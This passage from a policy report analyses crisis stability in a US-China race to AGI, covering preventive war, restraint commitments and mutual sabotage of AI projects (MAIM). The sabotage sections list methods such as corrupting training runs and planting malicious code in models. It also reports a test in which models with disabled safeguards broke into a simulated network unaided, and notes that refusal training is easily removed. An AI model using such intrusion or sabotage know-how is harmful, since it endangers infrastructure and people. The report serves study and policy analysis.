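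Participants' views of what a first-mover advantage would bring affected how seriously they took options that could help American AI but undermine crisis stability with China. Those who expected such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

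This supports the idea that beliefs about the size and permanence of the shift drive the decision. It is weak evidence of how often a real government would attack, because the participants advised only the American side, they faced no consequences, and the Chinese programme in the scenario had an unusually clear deadline. They also learned in the second turn that an American company might already have won.

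CNAS wants the government to run a more pointed exercise on when and how Washington might act to prevent a Chinese AGI. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reported that Jacob Stokes, the former Obama administration adviser who wrote the proposal, was proposing cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres. The defence analyst William Hartung called the plans reckless, and Chinese state media compared the use of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

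The headlines were stronger than the recommendation. CNAS's summary recommends an exercise, not an attack, and the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. But a Chinese official who read only the coverage could reasonably conclude that Americans were considering a preventive war, and might then have more reason to fear what the United States would do with a large lead.

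CNAS also recommends that the United States be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first. This would make an American attack less tempting, because a state that expects to catch up within a year through espionage has a higher *p'* than one that expects to stay behind. Likewise, China's ability to steal American AI could reduce China's incentive to attack.

### Making an attack less useful

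Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy changes both probabilities in the inequality. It isn't a plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

Making the American AI industry harder to disrupt lowers *p* for a country that is thinking of attacking it. In the starting example, a fall from 0.60 to 0.57 is enough to make waiting the better choice. Defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons raise America's own *p'* in case China gets ahead, which gives the United States less reason to attack China. If the United States were the declining state in the example, raising its later chance from 0.10 to 0.15 would be enough to make it better off waiting.

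These changes are small because the example is close to the dividing line. If the later period counts twice as much as the present, the defences would have to raise *p'* to 0.45. Someone who expects AGI to determine the balance of power for a century would weight the future even more heavily, and might think that no realistic defence would be good enough.

Hardened data centres also take years to build, and a rival can see them going up. Until they are finished, the rival's attack would still have a 0.60 chance of success, and the rival now knows that this chance is about to fall. The programme could therefore create the kind of incentive to attack early that it is meant to prevent. Spreading computing across many ordinary sites might be safer than building a few conspicuous hardened ones, because the attacker would have no obvious last moment to act.

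Some defences would also frighten the rival. If the United States protected itself so well that China could no longer retaliate, America's *p'* would rise and China's would fall. Kent found the same problem with missile defences. Resilience reassures a rival more when it helps a country survive an attack without helping it launch one.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* supports a similar combination of resilience, assurance and mutual restraint as an alternative to keeping the peace by threatening preventive attack. A country can build resilience alone, but assurance is harder because the rival has to believe it.

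### Promising not to use the advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) try to solve the commitment problem directly. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if powerful AI allowed it to. They call such a threat "trampling".

The task is easier if other countries are uncertain. An adversary might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one for trampling. If the adversary thinks each of these is 90 percent likely given the ones before, it puts the chance of trampling at 73 percent. In the earlier example, it attacks if the chance is above 30 percent, so it would attack here. If American promises reduced the third probability from 90 to 30 percent, the overall chance would fall to 24 percent and the adversary would wait, even though it wasn't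 completely convinced.

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why ordinary signals of good intentions may fail. First, AI would change the incentives of the country making the promise, so a penalty that looks large today may be trivial later. If AI made the prize ten times as valuable, a penalty worth a tenth of today's prize would be worth only a hundredth of the later one. Second, governments change. If each new presidential term brought a 10 percent chance of a government willing to trample its rival, the chance of at least one such government over five terms would be 41 percent. Promises are therefore more useful if the adversary expects to catch up soon.

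A public promise is the simplest signal. It has some value because breaking it would damage America's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and foreign governments could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think America would still have some reason to protect its reputation, because ruling as a tyrant might be less attractive than leading a prosperous world, but they doubt that this would be enough.

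Spending money to prove good intentions works even less well, because an aggressive government has more reason to pay than a restrained one. Avoiding a preventive war gives it the chance to dominate everyone afterwards. In many other disputes, only a sincere government is willing to pay for an expensive signal. Here, if peace is worth 5 to a restrained government and 9 to an aggressive one, the aggressive government will match any payment the restrained one would make. Spreading the payments over many years doesn't help, because the aggressive government can keep paying until it is ready to attack.

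A refundable deposit is more promising. The United States would place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its commitment. In the two-period model, the deposit would have to be worth more than the share of the later prize that the United States had promised to give up. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the gains from exploiting a decisive advantage could exceed any deposit a government would agree to, and that escrow on this scale has little precedent. Somebody would also have to hold the assets where a dominant United States couldn't take them back.

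The most ambitious proposal is to make trampling impossible. Developers might build AI systems without the abilities it requires, such as designing new superweapons, or train them to refuse to help with it. This would keep the adversary's *p'* from collapsing without the United States having to promise the adversary anything. As a modest start, developers could write respect for national sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI should behave.

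Today's methods can't provide a guarantee. Users regularly get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse. An adversary would also need to know that there was no secret system without these limits. Even a system that kept to its limits might make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without those limits. Special hardware might enforce some limits, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that developing it could take several years.

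They suggest using several weaker measures together, with regular diplomacy to find out whether the other side believes them. Private assurances are easy to give and so prove little, but repeated contact can at least show whether a new government still holds its predecessor's views.

Private companies, not the government, are building the most advanced American AI. But Patell and Guest argue that the government could buy the technology or become more involved in its development, and that adversaries may not distinguish between the two anyway. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

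Patell and Guest argue that by making concessions to an adversary, the United States would be protecting itself from a very destructive war. It did the same in the Cold War when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

These measures are mainly meant to stop a weaker country from attacking the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger is that the leader will attack to keep its monopoly. To prevent that, the weaker country would have to convince the leader that it would not exploit its own AGI once it caught up, and it would face the same doubts about its promises. The leader could also promise not to attack, but a promise alone would not remove its incentive to attack, because in the two-period example it expects 1.61 from war and at most 1.36 from peace.

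## Sabotage of rival AI projects

A government that fears a rival's AGI could sabotage the project without going to war, by corrupting training runs or cutting the power to data centres. This would cost far less than fighting and might gain the government enough time to catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues think that great powers will sabotage each other's projects in this way, and that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

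### Who deters whom, and from what

Under MAIM, the United States and China watch each other's AI projects, and each threatens to disable any project aimed at sole dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that neither can safely ignore such a project, because a rival that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone.

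Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most important act to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. According to the paper, a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, 2025) lists attacks China might make on US AI projects in order of severity, starting with ones it could deny. China might first launch cyberattacks on training runs, then secretly hire criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. The more severe options are assassinating leading researchers, striking data centres with conventional missiles, and using nuclear weapons, including detonations high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States. Delaney thinks each step is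 much less likely than the one before.

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that states will behave this way whether or not anyone advises them to. MAIM also recommends that they make the arrangement safer by discussing where their limits lie, escalating in small steps, letting each other verify what they are building, and not fortifying their projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance.

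Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, breaks the forecast into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent likely).
- If so, China will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage (60 percent).
- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

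Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes. Someone who put each claim at 80 percent would get 51 percent. Critics of MAIM mostly dispute the second and third claims.

### The likeness to mutual assured destruction

Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could destroy the other without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and colleagues see a similar restraint in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), where a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its projects, much as a nuclear attacker could expect retaliation.

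Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival project succeeds. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM therefore inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems are structured differently. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say that the parallel with mutual assured destruction was mainly a teaching aid.

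Some writers call sabotage of a rival's AI project "preemption". Under the definitions in *Striking First*, it would usually be prevention, because the saboteur fears what its rival will be able to do later.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that a state can usually tell who has fired a missile at it, but may not know who was behind a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer this by pointing out that a saboteur under MAIM isn't responding to an attack, so it has no attacker to identify and only has to know whose project it wants to stop.

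The AI projects in MAIM also resemble cities in the Cold War, which is a closer parallel than the one between sabotage and retaliation. Nuclear deterrence was most stable when each side's weapons were safe from attack and its cities were vulnerable. Similarly, the vulnerability of AI projects is tolerable as long as a state that loses its project can still sabotage the other's. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article says that it normally could, which is probably true if the saboteurs rely on missiles or human hackers.

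A state's ability to retaliate after losing its AI project is less certain if its means of retaliation rely on AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Their safeguards were disabled, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave them some extra access, but the result suggests that advanced AI could itself become a means of sabotage. A state that depended on its best models for cyberattacks would lose some of its ability to retaliate if it lost its project. The project would then be both a weapon and a target, like the bombers of the 1950s, and each side would have a reason to strike first.

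### Whether sabotage would stop a project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that engineers monitor training closely and, if they noticed interference, could return to a copy of the model saved before the damage. Physical damage would also be hard to spread widely, because AI chips are located at many sites and run by different companies. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

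In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides' projects but stopped neither. The sample is small, and the results depend partly on how effective the exercises' designers assume an attack would be.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more fragile. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a country could otherwise spend on the race.

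Delaney adds that China could sabotage an American model without destroying anything, by hiding malicious code in it or merely claiming to have done so. The American government might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes, even if its engineers found nothing wrong.

*Against racing to AGI* assigns payoffs to the race as supporters of racing see it. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this description of the race and warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but the numbers can illustrate how the threat of sabotage would work and how effective sabotage would have to be.

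Suppose a country that holds back will sabotage a rival that races, and succeeds with probability *m*. If the sabotage succeeds, both countries get 2, as in an even race. If it fails, the racer gets 4 and the other country gets 0, as before. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 4 − 2*m*, and the critical risk is 2*m* − 1.

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Lone racer gets | Its rival gets | Critical risk |
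|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 0.0 | None (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 25% | 3.5 | 0.5 | None (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 60% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.80 |

If sabotage works less than half the time, both countries race anyway. If it works more often, the threat of sabotage turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. This is the strongest argument for MAIM, because that change would otherwise require an agreement based on trust.

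In a race toward advanced AI, sabotage that only delays a rival can still succeed if the delay is long enough for the saboteur to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney thought China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote their article. A six-month delay would have been enough to close that gap, but not a gap of three years. The saboteur might also have to attack again each time the rival recovered.

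Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going. In the example, holding back would then be worth 2 instead of 3, and a lone racer would do better than a country that held back unless sabotage was certain to succeed. The threat deters only if a country is better off holding back than having its project wrecked.

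Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a country determined to race, because that country would have to spend heavily on protection and might switch to less dangerous methods. Delaney addresses the problem more directly, arguing that a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI development in return for an American slowdown. By slowing down, the United States would then gain limits on Chinese AI that it couldn't get by racing.

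### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project also means threatening to risk war. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that even a cyberattack could be dangerous, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. According to Delaney, China also seems to have no long-range missile that it could fire at the United States and that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear.

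The example shows how little risk a saboteur can accept. Sabotage that succeeds 75 percent of the time raises the payoff of a country facing a lone racer from 0 to 1.5. If a nuclear war would lower that payoff by 100, sabotage is worthwhile only if its chance of leading to one is below 1.5 percent. If sabotage succeeds half the time, the limit is 1 percent. A lower chance of success therefore also makes the threat of sabotage less credible.

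The defenders answer that states could begin with small steps. States already spy on each other's technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, so Hendrycks and Khoja don't think they would need much persuading. A few limited attacks would show that the saboteur was serious and give the rival a chance to stop. Delaney thinks such attacks could matter for China in particular, because it has issued many "final warnings" and done little to follow through.

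This answer is convincing for the early steps, but MIRI expects most of those attacks to cause only delay. The attacks most likely to stop a project are the least credible, so much depends on whether a cyberattack could do lasting damage.

The target can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear limits. American leaders might also prefer it for political reasons, since opponents could portray a negotiated slowdown as giving in to blackmail.

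The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call a threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for total dominance, and consider sabotage self-defence. Governments currently treat training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

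### Knowing when to act

A large nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. For instance, when Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini, a foreign government could not have told from the statement how close the company was to fully automating its research.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation on its own, is clear enough to serve as a limit and would plainly justify sabotage. They add that limits don't have to be precise. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down its power grid.

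The power grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone would notice if it failed, whereas outsiders might mistake a recursion for an AI company's normal work. Vagueness about the response is also easier to tolerate than doubt about whether the forbidden act has happened.

Governments may also have too little time to respond. MIRI warns that a recursion could produce a decisive advantage before anyone could react, and calls recursion the latest possible point at which to draw a line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. A government that needs eight weeks to detect a recursion, confirm it and decide what to do would have about four months left for gradual escalation if the recursion took six months. A six-week recursion would be over before the government could take even the first step.

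MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors could check either far more easily than they could judge a model's capabilities. But an earlier line would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI, so countries might be less willing to accept it.

Wherever the line is, states have to see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to allow inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without inspections.

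This example shows how much inspections would matter. Suppose again that sabotage has a 75 percent chance of success and so gains 1.5 against a rival bidding for dominance, but that it also brings a risk of escalation that subtracts 0.5 whether or not the rival is bidding. A state should then sabotage only if it puts the chance of a bid above 0.5/1.5, or 33 percent. Its initial estimate is 10 percent, and its spies would report 80 percent of real bids. The last column shows whether it should sabotage the rival's project if they report a bid.

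| False alarms from ordinary projects | Chance that a reported bid is real | Sabotage? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | No |
| 10% | 47% | Yes |
| 2% | 82% | Yes |

With a false alarm rate of 20 percent, the state should ignore all reports, even correct ones, and a rival that knows this has no reason to fear sabotage. With a rate of 10 percent, the threat is believable, but more than half of the reports are wrong. A country that keeps within the limits could still lose its project, which weakens its reason to comply. Only the lowest rate makes the threat believable while leaving countries that comply mostly safe from sabotage.

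Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, note that an AI project would need to be secure enough to keep its technology from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for a rival government to observe and sabotage it. They think this arrangement would be stable only while observation and sabotage were both easy. They probably are easy while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but new training methods could change that.

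### Pressure to act early

A state that completes a superintelligence might be able to block any further attack, so its rivals would have to sabotage the project before then, without knowing when that will be. Rehman and colleagues fear that the likely result is a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and attack on weak evidence.

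The strength of this pressure depends on what a state risks by waiting. With the same gains and losses, a state that estimates a 50 percent chance of a bid gains 0.25 on average by acting now. If it waits a month for conclusive evidence, it can avoid attacking a rival that isn't making a bid, but it may be too late to stop one that is.

| Chance that a month's delay is too long | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
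|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. If so, a government could usually take a month to check its evidence before attacking without disastrous results. This weakens his own warning about hair-trigger attacks. It also weakens the case for MAIM, because no single step would bring dominance. Mazarr replies that leaders may believe in a sudden leap even if none is coming.

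Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the pressure comes from the race itself. Without MAIM, states would have the same fears, but no agreed limits and no sequence of smaller steps to try first. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

That fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It doesn't settle whether countries should leave their projects exposed to attack, which MAIM's supporters recommend and its critics oppose. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM would build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. Mazarr would instead hide, disperse and defend the AI industry, and have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's progress.

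The two approaches can't both be carried out in full, because protecting a project well makes it a less tempting target but also leaves rivals fewer ways short of war to stop it if it is reckless. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual threats of sabotage as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as high for a race run by the American government.

### The first-strike stability index for two AI projects

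Kent and Thaler's index, which compares how badly a side fares if it strikes first with how badly it fares if it strikes second, looks well suited to this problem. The illustration below applies it to two equal AI projects, using numbers invented for this report.

Damage here means the fraction of a project that sabotage destroys or sets back. Kent set the weight *w* on damage to the enemy at 0.3, but being ahead matters most in a race, so *w* is 1 here. With this weight, a country that loses 10 percent of its project is no worse off if its rival also loses 10 percent.

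| Event | Own damage | Rival's damage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| This country strikes first | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 |
| The rival strikes first | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 |
| Nobody strikes | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 |

Each country loses 0.9 by striking first and 1.0 under peace, so each would sabotage a rival that it knew to be peaceful, and the critical risk is −1. Each country's ratio is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, and the index is 0.67, which still looks reassuring because it is close to the 0.75 for two nuclear powers with survivable forces in the earlier example.

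As in the earlier example of a limited war, the index is high because striking first is only slightly better than striking second. But both outcomes are close to peace, so a small advantage is enough to make an attack worthwhile. When *w* is 1, a country gains from any exchange that hurts its rival more than itself.

The index can also rise, wrongly indicating greater stability, when two governments become more hostile. If *w* rises from 0.3 to 1 and the damage stays the same, the index rises from 0.62 to 0.67, while the critical risk falls from 0.58 to −1.

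Now suppose that any sabotage also brings a risk of escalation, which adds 0.2 to each country's expected loss. The risk could be, for example, a 1 percent chance of a war 20 times as bad as losing the whole project. A country then loses 1.1 if it strikes first and 1.3 if it is struck first, but still loses 1.0 if there is peace.

| Cost of escalation to each side | Index | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
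| 0 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

An escalation cost of 0.2 makes peace the better choice for a country that thinks the chance of an attack is below 33 percent, but the index rises only from 0.67 to 0.72. If a country had only an even chance of striking first against a rival that had also decided to strike, its critical risk would be 0.50.

MAIM needs states to attack a rival that is bidding for dominance, so a larger risk of escalation is not always better for it. Suppose such a bid raises a state's loss from doing nothing from 1.0 to 1.5. Sabotage brings a loss of 0.9 plus the loss from escalation, so the state would act against the bid only if the escalation loss were below 0.6. If it were below 0.1, the state would sabotage ordinary projects too. MAIM works in this example only if the escalation loss is between 0.1 and 0.6, and neither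 government can set the risk of escalation by itself.

### Root's sequence of games

The first of Root's games between the United States and China poses a similar problem. It is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what the other does, even though cooperation would bring more growth.

The illustration above shows why growth matters to that result. If countries cared only about who was ahead, two equal countries that sabotaged each other would lose nothing, because neither would gain on the other. They regret mutual sabotage only if it also destroys something they both value. With an escalation cost of 0.05 representing lost growth, a country that sabotages alone has a cost of 0.95, compared with 1.0 in peace. Both countries still attack, and with an equal chance of going first, each has a cost of 1.05, which is worse than peace.

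Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes as sources of instability. Repeated play is the most surprising of the three, since it can keep both countries cautious in Abraham and colleagues' model. But fear of a later race deters cheating only if the cheated country will still be able to respond. A wonder weapon could remove that ability, and a sabotaged country could fall further behind in each round. Either would give both countries a reason to attack early.

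Root's last extension adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, systems that don't do what their developers intend, and the spread of dangerous capabilities to others. These shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Katzke and Futerman include similar dangers from the start, which helps explain why they see a coordination game, while Root's first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

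Shared danger discourages sabotage if it comes from the attack, as escalation does, but if it comes from the rival's AI, sabotage might reduce it. Suppose the loss from escalation is 0.2, and crippling the rival's project would also make both countries safer by 0.15. The loss from striking first then falls from 1.1 to 0.95, below the loss of 1.0 under peace, so both countries prefer sabotage again.

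If an agreement, rather than an attack, made both countries safer by the same 0.15, the cost of peace would fall to 0.85. Sabotage would then add no further safety, and the critical risk would return to 0.33.

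## Where the cases agree and which Cold War assumptions fail

The same questions apply to surprise nuclear attack, careless AI companies and sabotaged data centres, although these are very different dangers. The critical risks in this table use the illustrative payoffs from the seven cases.

| Case | Who acts | Going first means | Going second costs | Can both hold back? | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
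| Surprise nuclear attack | Two governments | Launching before the rival does | Most of one's forces and many cities | Yes | 0.60 |
| Kent and Thaler's index | Two governments | Destroying weapons before they are used | More damage at home, less to the enemy | Yes, but the index leaves peace out | 0.80 with survivable forces, 0.02 with vulnerable ones |
| Trading safety for speed | AI companies | Winning with fewer precautions | The prize | Yes for one large shortcut, no for many small ones | 0.50 for the large shortcut |
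| Accelerating a programme | Two governments | Speeding up while the rival is cautious | A lower chance of reaching AGI first | Yes | 0.36, or none if the shared cost is low |
| Deploying AGI | Two governments | Deploying before the rival | The prize, with the same risk of catastrophe | Not in Tan's model | 0.80 once waiting is possible |
| Preventive war | A declining state | Attacking while still strong | Bargaining power later | Yes, but the decline continues | None |
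| Sabotage | Two governments | Disabling the rival's project | A setback to one's own project | Yes | 0.33 with a risk of escalation, −1 without |

The payoffs are invented, so these numbers don't show that governments would find it easier to hold back from deploying AGI (0.80) than from accelerating (0.36). But every critical risk in the last column depends on the same two costs. The cost of a false alarm is what a player loses by acting when its rival would have waited. The cost of hesitating is what it loses by waiting when its rival acts. The general formula then becomes:

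critical risk = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of hesitating)

For accelerating, the two costs are 9 and 16. For deploying AGI, they are 40 and 10.

A catastrophe that would hurt everyone mainly makes false alarms more harmful, because a country that acts needlessly brings the danger on itself. Defeat makes hesitation more harmful, since only the loser suffers from it. Two officials who both call AGI extremely dangerous can therefore recommend opposite policies if one means losing control of it and the other means living under a rival that has it.

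Weapons that can survive an attack make it more dangerous to act on a false alarm and less dangerous to hesitate. Among the AI cases, only the threat of sabotage has both effects, and only if sabotage usually works.

### Fear of attack and fear of decline

Preventive war has no critical risk because the attacker isn't worried about what its rival is about to do. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Goldstein uses this example in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to illustrate how expected shifts in power lead to attacks. Proof that Iraq had no plans to attack that year would not have removed Israel's reason for the raid.

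The same information can reduce a state's fear of imminent attack and increase its fear of a rival's future power. Suppose inspectors tell Beijing that an American company is a year away from AGI and that Washington is not planning any attack. China would no longer have a reason to strike preemptively, but if it had been considering a preventive strike, it would now know that it had a year to carry one out.

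Most AI race models resemble preemption, although they involve no attacks. A company that cuts its testing because it expects a rival to do the same is acting on a belief about the rival's next move, and better information might change its mind. Sabotage can be preemptive, if a government expects its own project to be sabotaged, or preventive, if it fears what the other project will produce.

Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons usually focus on the technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics she cites object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and is developed largely by private organisations. Hatz replies that a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can still be instructive if one understands why. The same approach works for measures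 of crisis stability, because one can check each of their assumptions separately.

### Whether outsiders can count AI

Kent's calculation starts with the number and type of each side's weapons. In her chapter of the collection she and her colleagues produced, Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. Progress depends on data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily assess.

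In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Two days later *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Outsiders had missed nine months of progress that would have taken about five years at the old rate.

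Outsiders received these figures about nine months after the acceleration began, and only because OpenAI chose to publish them. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind when they wrote. A rival could therefore have gained or lost a lead of that size before the figures appeared.

Some of this was visible earlier. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the jump fits what people already knew. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and in about March its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as the result of two years of research arriving at once. Public tests had also shown a different kind of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of faster progress on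 three of four measures of capability and attributed it to models trained to reason.

But the measures differ on when progress sped up. According to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indices of capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss data. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

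Loss has also failed to reflect real progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A government that judged its rival by loss alone would have seen very little progress while models were learning to reason.

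Governments could instead count data centres, but this would be a less reliable guide to capability if the same amount of computing power can produce different amounts of capability. A METR employee, speaking personally in a quote published by Don't Worry About the Vase, says much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

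Kreps fears a long approach to AGI because of this uncertainty. She argues that when governments can't tell how a rival interprets risk or where it draws its limits, they assume the worst. Her example is the early Cold War. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and intentions, and they went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. So the assumption that forces can be counted did not always hold, even for nuclear weapons.

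Kreps hopes that AGI itself could reduce the uncertainty. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and if both sides' forecasts roughly agreed, fewer crises would begin with a misreading. She assumes that developers reveal enough for others to follow their progress, but concedes that a country that does so alone could put itself at a disadvantage.

OpenAI and Anthropic have at least partly escaped that problem. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both companies are American and were already calling for common limits, so their exchange is weak evidence of whether an American and a Chinese company would do the same.

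The formulas can handle poor counts. In the RAND model of two countries, suppose a government can't tell whether it would have a 40 percent or a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI first if it alone stayed cautious. If it thinks both are equally likely, it can use the average of 25 percent, which gives a critical risk of 0.20.

In that model, the threat of a later race can prevent cheating even when detection is slow. With a shared cost of 10, it does so as long as the chance of AGI arriving before anyone notices the cheating is below 62.5 percent. If detection takes nine months, the agreement survives unless AGI has more than about a 73 percent chance of arriving in any given year. These thresholds are optimistic because the model lets the cheated country catch up as soon as it discovers the cheating.

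### From capability to power

Even a perfect measure of AI capability would not show how much a country loses by coming second. Kent could estimate that 2,000 warheads would destroy about 80 percent of American value. No comparable estimate links a model's test scores to a country's power. Goldstein writes that there is no obvious way to convert the percentage of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly into a chance of victory.

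CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the information people receive, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and political effects that follow from the others. These don't all favour the country that develops AGI first. Loss of control could hurt it badly, and political upheaval at home could weaken it. To gain an advantage from the other three, a country would need AGI to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

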